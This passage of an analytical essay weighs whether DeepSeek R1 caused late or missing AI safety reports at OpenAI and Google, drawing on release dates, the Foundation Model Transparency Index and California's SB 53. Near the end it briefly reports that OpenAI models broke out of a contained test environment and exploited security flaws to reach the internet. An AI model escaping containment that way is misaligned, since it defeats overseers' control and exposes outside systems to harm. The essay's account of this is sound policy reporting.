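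Dating DeepSeek's influence from R1-Lite-Preview also requires more assumptions. That model had far less public impact than R1, and OpenAI and Google would have had to feel threatened by it and change their plans within about two weeks for it to cause the lapses of early December. Specialists at both companies surely noticed it, but a launch with a livestream, a new subscription and benchmark results takes longer than that to prepare, so OpenAI probably made most of its decisions about o1 and o1 pro before R1-Lite-Preview came out.

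Press attention also makes R1's effect harder to judge. After January 2025 journalists watched the companies more closely, and a missing report that might have passed unnoticed the previous autumn became a story. This explains some of the impression that standards had collapsed. It probably had little effect on the counts, which come mostly from release and publication dates. But the attention may have prompted Google to publish its overdue model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If embarrassment made companies publish sooner, it shortened the later delays and could have hidden some of the harm that R1 did.

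### Other pressures in the same months

American rivals were a more constant source of pressure than DeepSeek. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's developer conference and o1 six days before Gemini 2.0 Flash. One account of the Financial Times report on OpenAI's safety testing named Google, Meta and xAI as OpenAI's rivals. Another, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, mentions "new Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek", but only as background. It does not attribute the remark to any of the eight people who spoke to the newspaper, so it is weak evidence of what worried OpenAI's managers.

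The same account notes that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Investors who pay that much expect the company to stay ahead of all its competitors, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

The faster pace of releases also has a technical explanation. In the April framework, OpenAI wrote that it could deploy better models "more often than ever thanks to reasoning advances", because these unlock new capabilities with less training. It was introducing automated tests to keep up. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so this cause predates both R1 and its preview. This explanation is also consistent with what the OpenAI employee roon wrote in December about the growing number of cards.

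New methods may have given OpenAI a stock of improved models, and R1 may have persuaded Altman to launch some of them early. His promise to "pull up" releases makes sense only if some were nearly ready. On this account both causes were necessary, so there is no good way to say which mattered more.

In early 2025, OpenAI's on-time system cards alternated with late or missing ones. If the only cause had been too many cards for too few people, the delays should have grown steadily. For example, if a team needs 18 days for each card, a new model arrives every 14 days and the first card is on time, the second will be 4 days late, the third 8 and the fifth 16. OpenAI seems instead to have decided launch by launch how much a prompt card mattered, and to have found the time when it considered a release important enough. Workload probably influenced those decisions.

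Donald Trump's return to the presidency is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from R1, since both happened on 20 January 2025 and timing alone can't show whether a company was responding to R1 or to the inauguration. The White House commitments were made to the Biden administration, and a company might have expected the new one to care less about them. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes the Trump administration as favouring light regulation, and notes that an attempt in Congress to block most state AI laws for ten years failed that summer.

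The change of government may not have had much immediate effect. Nobody had enforced the commitments under Biden either, so a company that broke them risked little more than bad publicity both before and after the inauguration. Google still insisted in April that it had kept its word, which would be odd if it thought the promises had lapsed. Companies could also have started adjusting to the new government from the election on 5 November 2024. The same releases fall after that date as after R1-Lite-Preview, so the December lapses fit adjustment to the new government as well as they fit early pressure from DeepSeek. They also fit a busy month in which two rivals were trying to outdo each other before Christmas.

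### R1 as an accelerant

R1 may have sped up a change that had begun in 2024. This view is more plausible than either a break or plain continuity, but it combines a claim about model launches with a claim about safety reports, and the evidence for one is much stronger than for the other.

Altman's statement supports the claim about launches, and the two companies did release models more often after R1. But December 2024, before R1, was busier still, so R1 was not the only possible cause of a rush. There is almost no evidence for the claim about reports. Releases were, on average, documented no worse after R1, and OpenAI corrected the main fault in the o1 card within 11 days of R1's release.

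If R1 affected lapses only by causing companies to launch models earlier, its effect on the number of lapses was probably small. Suppose two of the seven later launches came before the end of April because of R1 and would otherwise have come in the summer. The later period had four lapses in seven releases, so at that rate those two launches would account for about one lapse (2 × 4/7 ≈ 1.1). The other three would have happened anyway. The number two is a guess, and Altman may have moved more launches or none. But R1 could account for most of the lapses only if it brought forward most of the launches, and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as part of a series it had begun before R1.

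The middle view could also be wrong about the direction of R1's effect. A hurried launch attracts scrutiny, and a company that expects scrutiny may take more care over its safety report. DeepSeek's success led newspapers that had paid little attention to system cards to cover AI, and some of the improvement in documentation in early 2025 may be an indirect result of R1. There is no direct evidence for this, but the dates are as consistent with it as with the opposite.

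### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides a check independent of the 14 releases counted so far. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers on 100 indicators, giving one point for each specified piece of information a developer discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports the results of the third edition alongside those of the first two.

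| Edition | Average score |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 41 |

The 17-point fall between the last two editions doesn't show whether the decline began before or after R1. The 2024 edition appeared in the month that OpenAI launched GPT-4o, nineteen months before the next one. That interval includes R1 and almost everything else in this history, including the late GPT-4o card and all the lapses of December 2024.

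The researchers also changed the index, replacing 55 of its 100 indicators, modifying 36 and keeping only nine. They deliberately made the criteria stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of its model's capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation", and now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Four of the 13 companies in the new edition were first-time entrants, and all four scored below average: DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. Without them, the average would have been about 49.

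Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report on themselves in 2024, and 30% in 2025. This is a real decline in openness, and the researchers had to compile the information themselves for companies such as Anthropic and Mistral. However, OpenAI and Google submitted reports in both years, and OpenAI's score still fell by 14 points and Google's by 6, which stricter indicators may partly explain.

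Most of the index has little to do with safety. It has 34 indicators for what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy, and Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about these. Only five indicators cover risks, and five cover mitigations, the measures a developer builds into the model to reduce those risks. Scores on these two subjects have not collapsed since *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

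| | Risks, 2023 | Risks, 2025 | Mitigations, 2023 | Mitigations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 57% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 29% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Average of all companies scored | 24% | 32% | 26% | 37% |

These percentages are based on very few indicators. Google's score on risks fell from two points out of seven to one out of five, and the questions differed between the two years. Still, OpenAI did slightly better on safety disclosure after R1 than in 2023, even though the rules were stricter and its overall score fell. Google scored poorly in both years, and its 2025 score on risks was the same as DeepSeek's.

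One indicator gives companies a point if they test a model's risks before release and publish the results at release. Only four of the 13 companies earned it, including OpenAI for o3. Google did not earn it for Gemini 2.5. Both results are consistent with the publication dates of the two companies' cards.

The index also allows a rough comparison between companies that all faced competition from R1 under the same federal government. Anthropic was another of the four that published risk results at release, while xAI scored zero on both risks and mitigations. Neither R1 nor the federal government can explain why the companies' conduct differed so much. Wan and colleagues similarly concluded that scores across the index mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency.

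If R1 were the main cause of the decline, the companies most exposed to it should have declined most. R1 was free to download, so it competed most directly with other developers that give away their models' weights. Meta and IBM both do this. Meta lost 29 points, but IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may want more documentation than the public does, and that seems to have mattered more than the threat from DeepSeek.

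### After the new laws

The laws that followed provide another test, because they changed what companies had to publish while competition continued. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a report that includes, among other things, the release date, the intended uses and restrictions, and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to Fisher Phillips. The law deals with missing and late reports but does less about reports that lack detail, since a summary can be short and nothing in that list requires a company to say which checkpoint it tested.

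Google began publishing its main cards on release day in November 2025, two months after California adopted the law and before it took effect. Whatever prompted the change, DeepSeek was still a competitor and the Trump administration still opposed strict regulation. Neither condition prevented prompt reports in November, so it is harder to believe that either made them impossible in the spring. R1's effect could have been a temporary shock that wore off by November, but that would not explain why Google had been publishing late, or not at all, before R1.

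Before-and-after comparisons are also weak evidence that laws such as California's SB 53 worked, just as they are weak evidence that R1 did harm. Google's improvement came soon after California acted, but OpenAI's began with o3-mini in January 2025, when no such law existed.

By 2026 the main dispute about OpenAI was over what its cards contained. In May it published a second safety policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The policy says OpenAI will assign each new model to one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, found no tiers in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Forlini quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, explaining that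 the law lets a company choose its own rules but then requires the company to follow them.

OpenAI had tested those models under its Preparedness Framework, and rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. It regards that framework as the foundation of its approach, and says the newer policy describes how the approach complies with the law. This is a reasonable answer for categories the two policies share, but not for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, far too little to influence a launch date.

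The accusation would have been hard to make about a release in 2024. OpenAI had promised to publish reports but had specified little of what they should contain, so critics could only complain that a report was late or disappointing. Now they can compare a card with a legally binding list. The law may therefore make lapses more visible while making the worst ones rarer, so the number of accusations would be a misleading measure of its effect.

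SB 53 also leaves much out. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and exploited security flaws to reach the internet. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not apply to the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. The law also did not settle whether a pro mode needs its own results. Two months after it took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without any that outside researchers could find.

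The European code's effect is harder to assess because safety reports under it go to the EU's AI Office, and the public can't easily check whether they arrive on time. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher for transparency than those that hadn't, mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. But the researchers scored models released by May 2025, before the code was final, so more transparent companies were probably just more willing to sign.

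The most recent assessment of SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), is cautious about the law's results. It presents the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules, with companies designing their own safety practices and the state checking their claims. California still has to strengthen the organisations that would check those claims and make sure that it hears about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. If those states record when each report appears and which version of the model it describes, a future comparison can draw on far more than 14 releases by two companies.
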